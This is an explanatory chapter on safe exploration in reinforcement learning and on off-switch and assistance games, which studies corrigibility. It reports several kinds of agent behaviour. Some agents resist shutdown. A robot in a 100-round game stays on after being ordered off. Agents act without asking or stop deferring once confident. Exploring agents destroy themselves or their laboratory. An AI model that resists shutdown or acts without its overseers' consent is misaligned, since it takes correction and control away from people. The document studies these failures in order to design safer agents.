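In the examples so far, the agent knew in advance what it would lose by looking. Often an agent doesn't know this, because the only way to learn what an action does is to take it. The action may put the agent in a trap, a situation where it can never again perform as well as it could have. For example, a robot that drives off a roof to find out what lies beyond the edge can't use what it learns.

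### Why most theory assumes that mistakes are recoverable

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two small worlds to show why traps are a problem for any theory of learning. In the first world, action $a$ earns 1 per step, while action $b$ leads to a state where the agent earns nothing forever. In the second world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by acting, and its first action may trap it permanently. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that starts with $a$ loses nothing in the first world and about 1,000 in the second. An agent that picks its first action by tossing a coin loses about 500 on average in each world.

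Researchers usually judge a learning agent by its regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. A good agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. In Kosoy's example, no agent can achieve this in both worlds, because a single mistake lowers its reward at every later step.

Most theorists therefore exclude traps by assumption. They may assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. They may return the agent to its starting point after each attempt. Or they may compare the agent only with the best policy from its present position, so that earlier mistakes don't count against it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with guarantees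 then essentially try every behaviour to see what works.

This is reasonable in a video game. *Trial without Error* (2017) notes that researchers don't care if an agent dies millions of times while learning to play an Atari game. It isn't reasonable for a surgical robot, and Kosoy adds that a simulation may leave out important details of the physical world.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that this assumption is more dangerous than most simplifications. An algorithm designed for a world without traps can fail completely in a world that has them, whereas one designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another. Suppose an agent in Kosoy's first world already favours the right action, but picks one of the two at random on 2% of steps to keep learning. It takes the fatal action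 on 1% of steps, so its chance of surviving 500 steps is less than 1%.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

If low regret is impossible in a world with traps, a theorist can ask for something weaker, which is that the agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

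$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average gap has to vanish:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Big[V^*_\nu(h_{<k}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<k})\Big] \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference between weak and strong optimality with two levers. One pays 1 with probability 2/3, and the other pays 1 with probability 1/3. Suppose an agent learns which lever is better but still tests the worse one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The tests become so rare that the average gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero, which is enough for weak optimality on this problem. The agent is not strongly optimal, because its value falls by the same amount at every test.

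An agent can avoid these regular drops by exploring at random. If it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, the probability shrinks to zero, but the expected number of explorations grows without limit, reaching about 14 after a million steps. Randomness is essential here because no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) cites an earlier proof of this.

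Under both definitions, an agent can still count as optimal after any disaster. Once it has fallen into a trap where every policy earns nothing, its own policy is as good as any other.

### How Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq explore

Occasional random actions are enough in simple environments, but not in every computable one. Suppose a useful feature of the world appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ will, on average, explore only once in its whole life while the feature is visible. Agents with guarantees in general environments therefore explore more systematically.

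A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts as though that environment were real for a period, and then draws again, with the periods getting longer over time. The true environment's probability never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and becomes familiar with the best policy. If a false environment predicts higher rewards, the agent will eventually draw it, follow the policy that is best in it, and find that the prediction was wrong. This makes the agent weakly asymptotically optimal. It also means that an agent that gives a 1% probability to an environment where jumping off a cliff is the best move will act on that belief in about 1% of its periods.

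BayesExp is also weakly asymptotically optimal. It seeks reward until the expected information gain from exploring exceeds a threshold, then explores for a while, behaving like a knowledge-seeking agent. The threshold falls over time, but these bursts of exploration still become less frequent because the total information the agent can gain is finite.

Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the agent that Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019 to show that strong asymptotic optimality is possible. It considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, each of them the plan that should teach it most in $m$ steps. At each step, the probability that it takes the next action of an $m$-step expedition that could have begun $k$ steps ago is

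$$\rho(m,k) = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\; \eta\,V^{IG}_{m,k}\right\}$$

where $V^{IG}_{m,k}$ is the expedition's expected information gain and $\eta$ is a constant that the designer chooses. Otherwise Inq takes the action that it expects to earn the most reward. The first term in the braces keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It limits one-step expeditions to a probability of 1/2 and each step of a two-step expedition to 1/12.

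Inq never commits to finishing an expedition, and must choose again at every step whether to continue. Because there is a finite amount to learn, the probability that Inq explores falls to zero, but any expedition that would still teach it something keeps some chance of being completed. Inq therefore eventually has accurate beliefs about the results of any course of action. The proof assumes that Inq considers the true environment possible, that its initial beliefs have finite entropy, and that it does not become ever more far-sighted.

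### Why such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem behind the title of Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper describes what these guarantees imply in a dangerous world. It uses the "No Heaven" assumption, which says that the agent cannot stay close to the maximum reward forever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward repeatedly, as long as its value, which averages over the future, doesn't approach 1.

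The main step is a lemma showing that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries everything. If a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring, then with probability 1 the agent will infinitely often follow any given computable plan for any given number of steps from that kind of situation.

The plan might be to press a red button that the agent passes every day. The proof works by contradiction:

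1. Suppose the agent presses the button $n$ times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one exactly until press number $n+1$, after which every reward is the maximum.
3. The agent never makes that press, so all its experience fits both worlds equally well.
4. In the second world, pressing the button is worth 1. The agent's own value stays below 1 by a fixed margin, because of the No Heaven assumption.
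5. The gap between the agent's value and the best value therefore never closes in the second world. That world is computable, so the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal after all.

The argument holds for every $n$, so the agent must keep pressing. This is true even if it considers the second world unlikely, because the definition requires success in every computable environment.

Cohen and colleagues give a childhood example of the same reasoning. One of them wondered whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

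Now suppose that some plan destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ whenever it follows the plan from a recurring situation. The agent will follow it infinitely often, and the chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \;\to\; 0.$$

It follows that, with probability 1, the agent either gets destroyed or reaches a point after which destruction is no longer accessible. A slightly weaker conclusion holds for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent. Either it gets destroyed or destruction is not regularly accessible, where "regularly" means at a positive fraction of all steps.

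Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it has lost the ability to destroy itself. They admit that the term doesn't suit a chess program, which never had this ability. But they argue that a capable agent in the physical world that has lost every means of self-destruction has also lost a huge part of its abilities in general. They give the example of a pen, which mental hospitals recognize as a means of self-harm. An agent locked in an empty room with nothing it could use to harm itself would count as incapacitated.

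The theorem applies to any event, so it doesn't depend on how destruction is defined. It also implies that the agent will eventually either burn down its laboratory or lose the ability to do so. This may worry people nearby more than the agent's own destruction.

The theorem does not establish when any of this will happen. Inq takes each step of a ten-step expedition with probability at most 1/1,100. Unless other expeditions include the same moves, it completes a given ten-step plan about once in $2.6 \times 10^{30}$ attempts. An easily reached danger, such as a red button on the wall, would matter within the lifetime of a real machine, but a danger that takes ten unusual steps to reach might not.

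The theorem also applies only to agents that must eventually do well in every computable environment. A designer could exclude worlds in which buttons that look fatal lead to paradise, and the proof would then fail. But Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all satisfy the lemma as they stand, even without the No Heaven assumption. Any destruction would be accidental, since none of these agents aims for it, but the result shows that a standard that sounded modest requires reckless behaviour.

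### A Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring

AIXI, the ideal reward-maximiser introduced earlier, is not asymptotically optimal. It plans using its current beliefs, so it tries an unknown action only if the expected gain in reward from what it might learn exceeds the expected loss. Cohen and colleagues use a simplified version to show how it can reach a point where no further experiment is worth making.

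Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step $i$, and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ The chance that action 1 gives a reward immediately is therefore 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the agent never tries action 1, its value is 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries the action once at the start, keeps using it if it pays, and otherwise returns to action 0 for good. That plan is worth

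$$0.25 \times 1 \;+\; 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \;=\; 0.5875,$$

so the agent should experiment.

Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and earns nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. To be generous to the experiment, assume that in every remaining case the next attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. Another attempt is still worth at most

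$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.9 \times 0.5 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{103}\times 1 \;\approx\; 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent will therefore never try action 1 again. With these numbers, a failure at step 9 or later is already enough to end its experiments.

The drawback is that the agent may stay wrong forever. If action 1 actually starts giving reward at step 150, the agent will get half the reward it could from then on and never find out. The agent accepted this risk because it estimated the chance of such a loss at only 1 in 103. Unlike the cautious agents that refuse free evidence, this agent would have to give up reward to get the evidence.

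How much the agent explores depends heavily on its prior. If it began 95% sure that action 1 would never yield a reward, even the generous calculation would give 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.4775, and the agent would never try that action.

A different prior can lead the same kind of agent into a trap. Suppose an untried button will give a reward of either 1 per step forever or 0 forever, and the safe alternative gives 0.5 per step. An agent that maximises expected reward will press the button if it assigns the good outcome a 51% chance, and so accepts a 49% chance of getting nothing forever. A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't have to try everything, but its planning protects it only as well as its prior describes the dangers, and it counts a disaster only as lost reward.

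### Mentee: letting a mentor explore

An agent can also learn about dangerous actions from someone who already knows which to avoid. Mentee, an agent that Cohen and colleagues propose in the same paper, never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot, it lets a mentor (a person or a trusted program) take the next action and watches what happens.

Mentee has beliefs both about the environment and about the mentor's policy. It estimates how much it would learn about the two together by following the mentor for $m$ steps. Its probability of handing over the next action is

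$$\beta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m}\,\sum_{k<m}\,\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,V^{IG}_{m,k}\Big\}$$

This resembles Inq's rule, except that the information gain comes from following the mentor instead of from the most informative plan Mentee could find. When Mentee does not hand control to the mentor, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, in any computable environment, the probability of handing over falls to zero and Mentee's value becomes at least as high as the mentor's. This is again because finite uncertainty allows only finite learning. If Mentee kept expecting to learn a lot, it would keep consulting the mentor until there was little left to learn. By then it can predict how well the mentor's policy would do, and it will change its behaviour if its own plan does worse.

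The test environment for Mentee was a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and reward dispensers. Each dispenser was at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor had access to the trap locations and avoided those cells, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it let the mentor choose the action on about 6.7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

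The grid shows that a mentor whose only skill is avoiding danger can still be very useful. The test was favourable, though, because the mentor had perfect knowledge of the only danger.

The mentor has to be trusted not to cause the disaster, but doesn't have to recognise it. This separates Mentee from systems in which a human watches and blocks bad actions. *Trial without Error* explains that, for some catastrophes, the overseer doesn't have to be good at the game, and only has to notice that a catastrophe is imminent and supply an action that averts it. That works if the agent can still change course at the last moment. Cohen and colleagues think blocking works better where the overseer can spot every risky action, but they doubt this will be possible in complex environments, where a dangerous sequence of actions may look harmless even though a mentor would be unlikely to stumble on it.

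Only Mentee's exploration is safe. If the agent generalises badly from what it has seen, it may conclude that an untested shortcut earns more reward and take it without asking. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could destroy itself this way.

### Delegating until the agent knows an action is safe

Kosoy's agent closes this gap by checking every action before taking it. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how an advisor behaves in it. The agent draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and works out the best action under it. It takes that action only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it delegates the decision to the advisor. The agent also drops hypotheses whose probability has become very low.

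This solves the problem of the two worlds with swapped actions. The agent can't safely take either action itself, because a sensible advisor would never take $a$ in the second world or $b$ in the first. So the agent delegates, and the advisor takes $a$. This rules out the second world, and from then on the agent can take $a$ without help.

Kosoy requires the advisor to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and that in every state it takes the best long-run action with more than some minimum probability $\epsilon$. It can otherwise be quite bad at the task. In a world without traps, even an advisor that acts at random is sane, and the agent can learn to do much better than the advisor.

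Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, whereas Mentee only has to match its mentor. As the discount $\gamma$ approaches 1, the bound on regret as a share of the maximum value shrinks like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent's horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls by a factor of 10 and the agent delegates 10 times as often in total, so the share of steps that need the advisor falls by a factor of 1,000.

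But the bound grows quickly with the number of hypotheses $N$, as $N^{3/2}$ or slightly faster. With ten hypotheses, the bound is uninformative unless the horizon is millions of steps long, if we ignore a constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified. The theorem also requires finite numbers of states and actions, and the designer has to choose the discount in advance. If the hypotheses don't include the true combination of world and advisor, the agent may treat a fatal action as safe.

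### Pessimism and respect for precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent itself cautious, and drop the requirement that the world have a finite number of states. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its beliefs. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models:

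$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta_t}\; V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$$

Suppose the agent has three models, with probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A familiar action is worth 0.5 in all of them. A new action is worth 0.9 in the first model, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third. With $\beta$ at 0.95, the agent needs to consider only the first two models, so it takes the new action, which is worth at least 0.8 in both. With $\beta$ at 0.99, the agent must also consider the third model, where the new action is worth 0, so it prefers the familiar action even though the new one is worth 0.87 on average.

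An agent like this would explore too little to learn much, so it too can defer to a mentor. It samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. It defers if the mentor would do better than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst case of zero. As with Mentee, the probability of deferring falls to zero, and the agent's value becomes at least as high as the mentor's.

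The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let $E$ be such an event, simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time, without the mentor having chosen the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the probability the agent initially gives to the true world $\mu$. The number $c_E$ measures how this compares with the probability of a second world, which matches the true one until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on.

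This second world is the reverse of the one in the red-button proof, where an untried action led to heaven. Until $E$ happens, any evidence against the second world counts equally against the true one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore never rules out the second world, and sees a worst case of zero in any action that would cause $E$. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, which is useful because people would struggle to list every possible disaster in advance.

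The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose it initially gives the true world a probability of one in a million, and $c_E$ is one in a thousand. Limiting the chance of $E$ to 1% then requires a $\beta$ that leaves out no more than $10^{-11}$ of the agent's beliefs. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a long time, so that the agent comes to give the true world a much higher probability. If that probability reached one half, the agent could leave out five millionths of its beliefs.

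The theorem doesn't restrict what the mentor does, so people have to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster. The theorem also applies to an event only until that event first occurs. If the mentor leaves a valve open by mistake even once, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same.

The theorem also applies to good events that have never happened before. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing a new kind of accident will also avoid being the first to cause many useful things. Cohen and Hutter still hope that the agent would outperform a human mentor by exploiting patterns that people overlook. In their only formal example, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. Their argument for complicated tasks is informal, and they offer no practical algorithm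 because the calculation is intractable for all but very simple sets of models.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid Bayesian models. In their setting, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. A low average risk is not enough, because an agent with a 0.1% risk per step has less than one chance in 20,000 of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps.

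The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. Plaut and colleagues first prove that this can't work in general. If the agent asks at a shrinking fraction of steps, then in some problems it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 times. At least 90% of the sections never get a question, and there the agent guesses wrong about half the time. With the largest penalty the construction allows, each wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, so about 450,000 wrong guesses leave roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding it.

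Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. The first is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The second, which they call local generalisation, is that advice for one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $x$ and $x'$ are two situations. The constant $L$ limits how quickly advice gets worse with the distance between them.

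The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's actions, occasionally querying the mentor at random to improve its predictions. Before taking a predicted action, it checks for a sufficiently similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds none, it queries the mentor. Learning keeps the number of wrong actions small, and querying in unfamiliar situations keeps the risk from each wrong action small. As the number of steps grows, the agent's query rate and its added chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor both go to zero.

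The theorem therefore guarantees only that the agent can be almost as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid high-stakes applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

An agent may avoid catastrophe by doing nothing, so it also needs to earn reward. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could earn high reward in a world with irreversible actions while asking for help less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it can. They measured regret by how far the agent's reward fell short of the mentor's. Unlike Kosoy, they allow infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same state twice.

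The proof extends the idea of catastrophe to any mistake that takes the agent into worse states than the mentor would have reached. If an algorithm guarantees a total expected damage of at most $\delta$ over $T$ steps, for every pattern of risks that satisfies local generalisation, then its regret is at most $(T+1)\delta$. For example, if total expected damage is at most 0.01 over 1,000 steps, regret is at most about 10 out of a possible 1,000.

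The guarantee becomes weak when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. If it takes $n$ numbers, the bound on the number of questions over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table shows this bound as a fraction of the steps, ignoring constant factors.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Fraction of steps, after a million steps | Fraction of steps, after a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
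| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

An agent with a camera needs far more than 100 numbers, so the theorem allows it to ask at almost every step for any realistic length of time. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent a set of examples to start with, so it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

The agent must also know exactly how similar two situations are. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray may carry nearly the same cancer risk, or the risk may jump at 3 mm, in which case the agent must treat them differently. Reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is an unsolved problem in machine learning, and an agent that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one won't ask its mentor for help.

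A mentor can also help by making the surroundings safer, which is closer to what parents do. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents try to keep a child's environment nearly free of traps, so that a child who explores may break an arm but not a neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to judge which unknown risks are too dangerous to investigate. Training an agent in a laboratory or simulation takes the same approach, but Plaut and colleagues expect any sufficiently general agent to meet situations after deployment that its training did not cover.

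## Uncertainty about human preferences as a reason to accept oversight

A mentor can show an agent which actions are dangerous. The agent can also learn what people want it to do from their decisions, including a decision to switch it off.

An agent that is sure of its goal generally has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because, in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists four ways to remove this reason. Designers can make the agent indifferent to shutdown, keep it from learning that shutdown is possible, make it prefer to be off, or make it uncertain about its goal but confident that people know what the goal is. *The Veto Variable* describes a further proposal, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, for an agent that has no preference between longer and shorter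 futures and would not need to be uncertain about its goal.

According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a good solution must ensure that the shutdown switch keeps working, that the agent never triggers it itself, and that the agent does its job well while it is running.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and a machine share a reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, their actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and the human's preferences $\theta$. Both players start with the same prior over $\theta$, but only the human observes $\theta$ (*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, 2026). Older papers call this model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

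The machine learns about $\theta$ by watching the human. If it can predict what a person with each possible $\theta$ would do, Bayes' rule gives

$$b'(\theta) \;\propto\; b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s,\theta)$$

where $\pi^H$ is the predicted probability of the human's action. Once the machine has such a model of the human, $\theta$ is one more hidden fact and the game becomes a POMDP. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use this reduction to build an assistant from a language model.

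What the machine learns from the human's action depends on what the human would have done with other preferences. It learns a lot from a refusal if the human accepts most proposals, but nothing if the human refuses everything.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give responses that people rate highly. That training discourages the model from asking clarifying questions, because it rewards single responses. In an assistance game, the machine's reward depends on what the human really wants instead of on a rating, so it gains nothing from a response that only looks good.

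### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the assistance game to one decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
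- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either approves, which yields $U$, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A human who always picks the better option approves when $U$ is positive and uses the switch when it is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, $U$ or 0, and the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(U,0)\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big)$$

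This is again the value of information, where the information comes from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative, for the same reason that free evidence can't hurt an ideal planner. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In that case the robot also has no reason to switch itself off, because waiting for the human's decision is better.

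The argument holds only if the human's decision depends on $U$. Lightning could also disable the robot, but it would be just as likely to strike when the plan was good, so the robot has no reason to defer to it. The robot must also care about the human's payoff. A robot whose only goal is to make paperclips may be very unsure about the price of steel, but a human's decision to switch it off would not help it make more paperclips.

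### Booking a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. An AI assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice but is unsure how much she would like it. Rob considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely, so booking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the stay is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses, which yields 0, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

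Alice's answer is therefore worth 18 − 10 = 8. All of this value comes from her refusals, which have a probability of 0.4 and prevent an average loss of 20. Learning exactly how much she would like the hotel would not be worth more, because Rob only needs to know whether the stay is better than nothing.

Rob should ask even if it is fairly confident. Suppose it considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely, so it is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking is still better, though now by only 0.5.

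So far, asking Alice has had no downside, and she has never made a mistake. Rob has valued and trusted her answer, and has known nothing relevant that she didn't. Critics have examined what happens when each of these conditions fails.

### Questions that cost something

Rob should book the hotel without asking if asking costs more than 8. When Rob is more confident, that threshold drops to 0.5.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off every time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would demand so much attention that it would be practically useless. The best robot will therefore sometimes act without asking. Because such a robot still shuts off when told to, even though it doesn't always ask first, Freedman and Gleave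 are unsure whether to call it corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested an assistant that asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. To estimate the improvement, it generates several interpretations of what the user might mean and simulates the user's answer. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask good questions, and it used roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked, and it beat assistants that chose questions by information gain.

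The assistant often found no benefit in asking first when users could correct its work afterwards. If Alice can cancel a hotel booking for free, Rob can book the hotel and let her object. She still has the final decision, but only because the booking can be undone. An agent that wrongly believes it can undo an action will skip questions it should ask.

A robot also loses more by being switched off when it has more than one task. Freedman and Gleave consider a robot with 100 rounds ahead of it and two possible actions, one good and one bad. It proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut off. In the one-round game, it would lose nothing by obeying. With 99 rounds left and another action to ask about, it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the other action in the next.

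The robot disobeys because the human can refuse a proposal only by ending the whole game. Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third reply, "wait", meaning the robot should drop the proposal but stay on. The robot can then infer from a shutdown order that none of its other actions would help either, so it has no reason to stay on. The fix works only if the human uses "wait" and the shutdown order correctly. Even without the fix, the robot in their example does not carry out the action the human rejected, and Freedman and Gleave suggest that many failures of this kind may be mild.

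A machine can have a reason to ask even if it isn't uncertain about human preferences. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a machine learns from rewards when to act alone and when to ask. The rewards are its only reason to defer, so how well this works depends on them.

### A human who makes mistakes

Wängberg and colleagues consider a human who sometimes picks the worse option. Suppose Alice does this with probability $\varepsilon$, however much is at stake. Asking is then worth

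$$(1-\varepsilon)\times 0.6 \times 30 \;-\; \varepsilon \times 0.4 \times 20 \;=\; 18 - 26\varepsilon$$

This is more than 10 only if $\varepsilon$ is below 8/26, or about 31%. If Alice makes mistakes more often than that, Rob should book without asking.

A general condition includes both mistakes and costs. Let $G$ be the action's expected gain, which is the probability that the action is good times how good it is on average in that case. Let $L$ be the expected loss, calculated in the same way for the cases where the action is bad. If asking costs $c$, it is better than acting at once when

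$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L \;-\; \varepsilon\, G \;>\; c$$

The first term is the loss that correct refusals prevent, and the second is the gain that mistaken refusals lose. In the original example, $L$ is 8 and $G$ is 18, so if asking carries a penalty of 3, Alice's error rate has to be below 19%. For the case where asking has no penalty, the table shows how quickly Rob's tolerance for mistakes falls as Rob becomes more confident.

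| Values Rob considers equally likely | Value of booking | Value of a correct answer | Highest error rate at which Rob asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 0.005 | 0.01% |

Real people are probably more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a human who approves with probability

$$\pi^H(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

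When $\beta$ is close to zero, this person almost never makes a mistake. When $\beta$ is very large, the person in effect tosses a coin. Suppose the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that the robot then defers exactly when

$$|\mu| \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

If Rob's belief is instead a bell curve with the same mean and variance as his original one ($\mu = 10$, $\sigma^2 \approx 833$), he defers as long as $\beta$ is no more than about 42. At that limit, Rob is uncertain enough to defer to Alice even though she would approve a stay worth −40 about 28% of the time and one worth −5 about 47% of the time.

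A robot that already knows what to do gains nothing from letting a human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's objective is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

Other machines can also change whether a robot defers. Suppose two robots each have Rob's original belief about their own action, and the human has a $\beta$ of 20. Each robot defers if the mean of its belief is no more than 20.8, so each would defer if the other were off. Now suppose taking both actions adds a known bonus of 20. If one robot is going to act, the other's action is worth 30 on average, which is above the limit, so it acts too, and each robot's decision to act justifies the other's. Agrawal and colleagues prove that deferring agents stay deferential as a group when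 the values of their actions add up, but may not when the actions interact.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful if its designer tries to strengthen deference by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In their simulations, the human did best when the robot's uncertainty matched its evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. For example, a robot with no information about Alice's tastes may readily ask her about a hotel, but it has no basis for suggesting one.

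People can also make fewer mistakes if the questions are easier. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking about small, simple steps instead of long plans, though this means asking more often, which increases the total burden. A reader commented on their article that small steps are not always easy to judge. For example, few people could tell whether it was safe to send a particular string of bits over the internet.

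### An agent that doesn't trust the answer

Neth questions whether a machine would value the answer. Cautious agents sometimes refuse free evidence, and an agent that doubts it will update its beliefs correctly may do the same. Neth argues that real agents should have such doubts, because exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation and physical systems can malfunction.

These doubts matter less when the human's decision takes effect automatically, as it does in the off-switch game. If Alice never errs, asking yields at least as much as booking or doing nothing, whatever the hotel is worth to her. Even a very cautious agent should therefore ask. The agent that squares probabilities, for example, values booking at −6.7 and asking at 7.2. Rob only has to let Alice decide, so it doesn't need to interpret her answer correctly.

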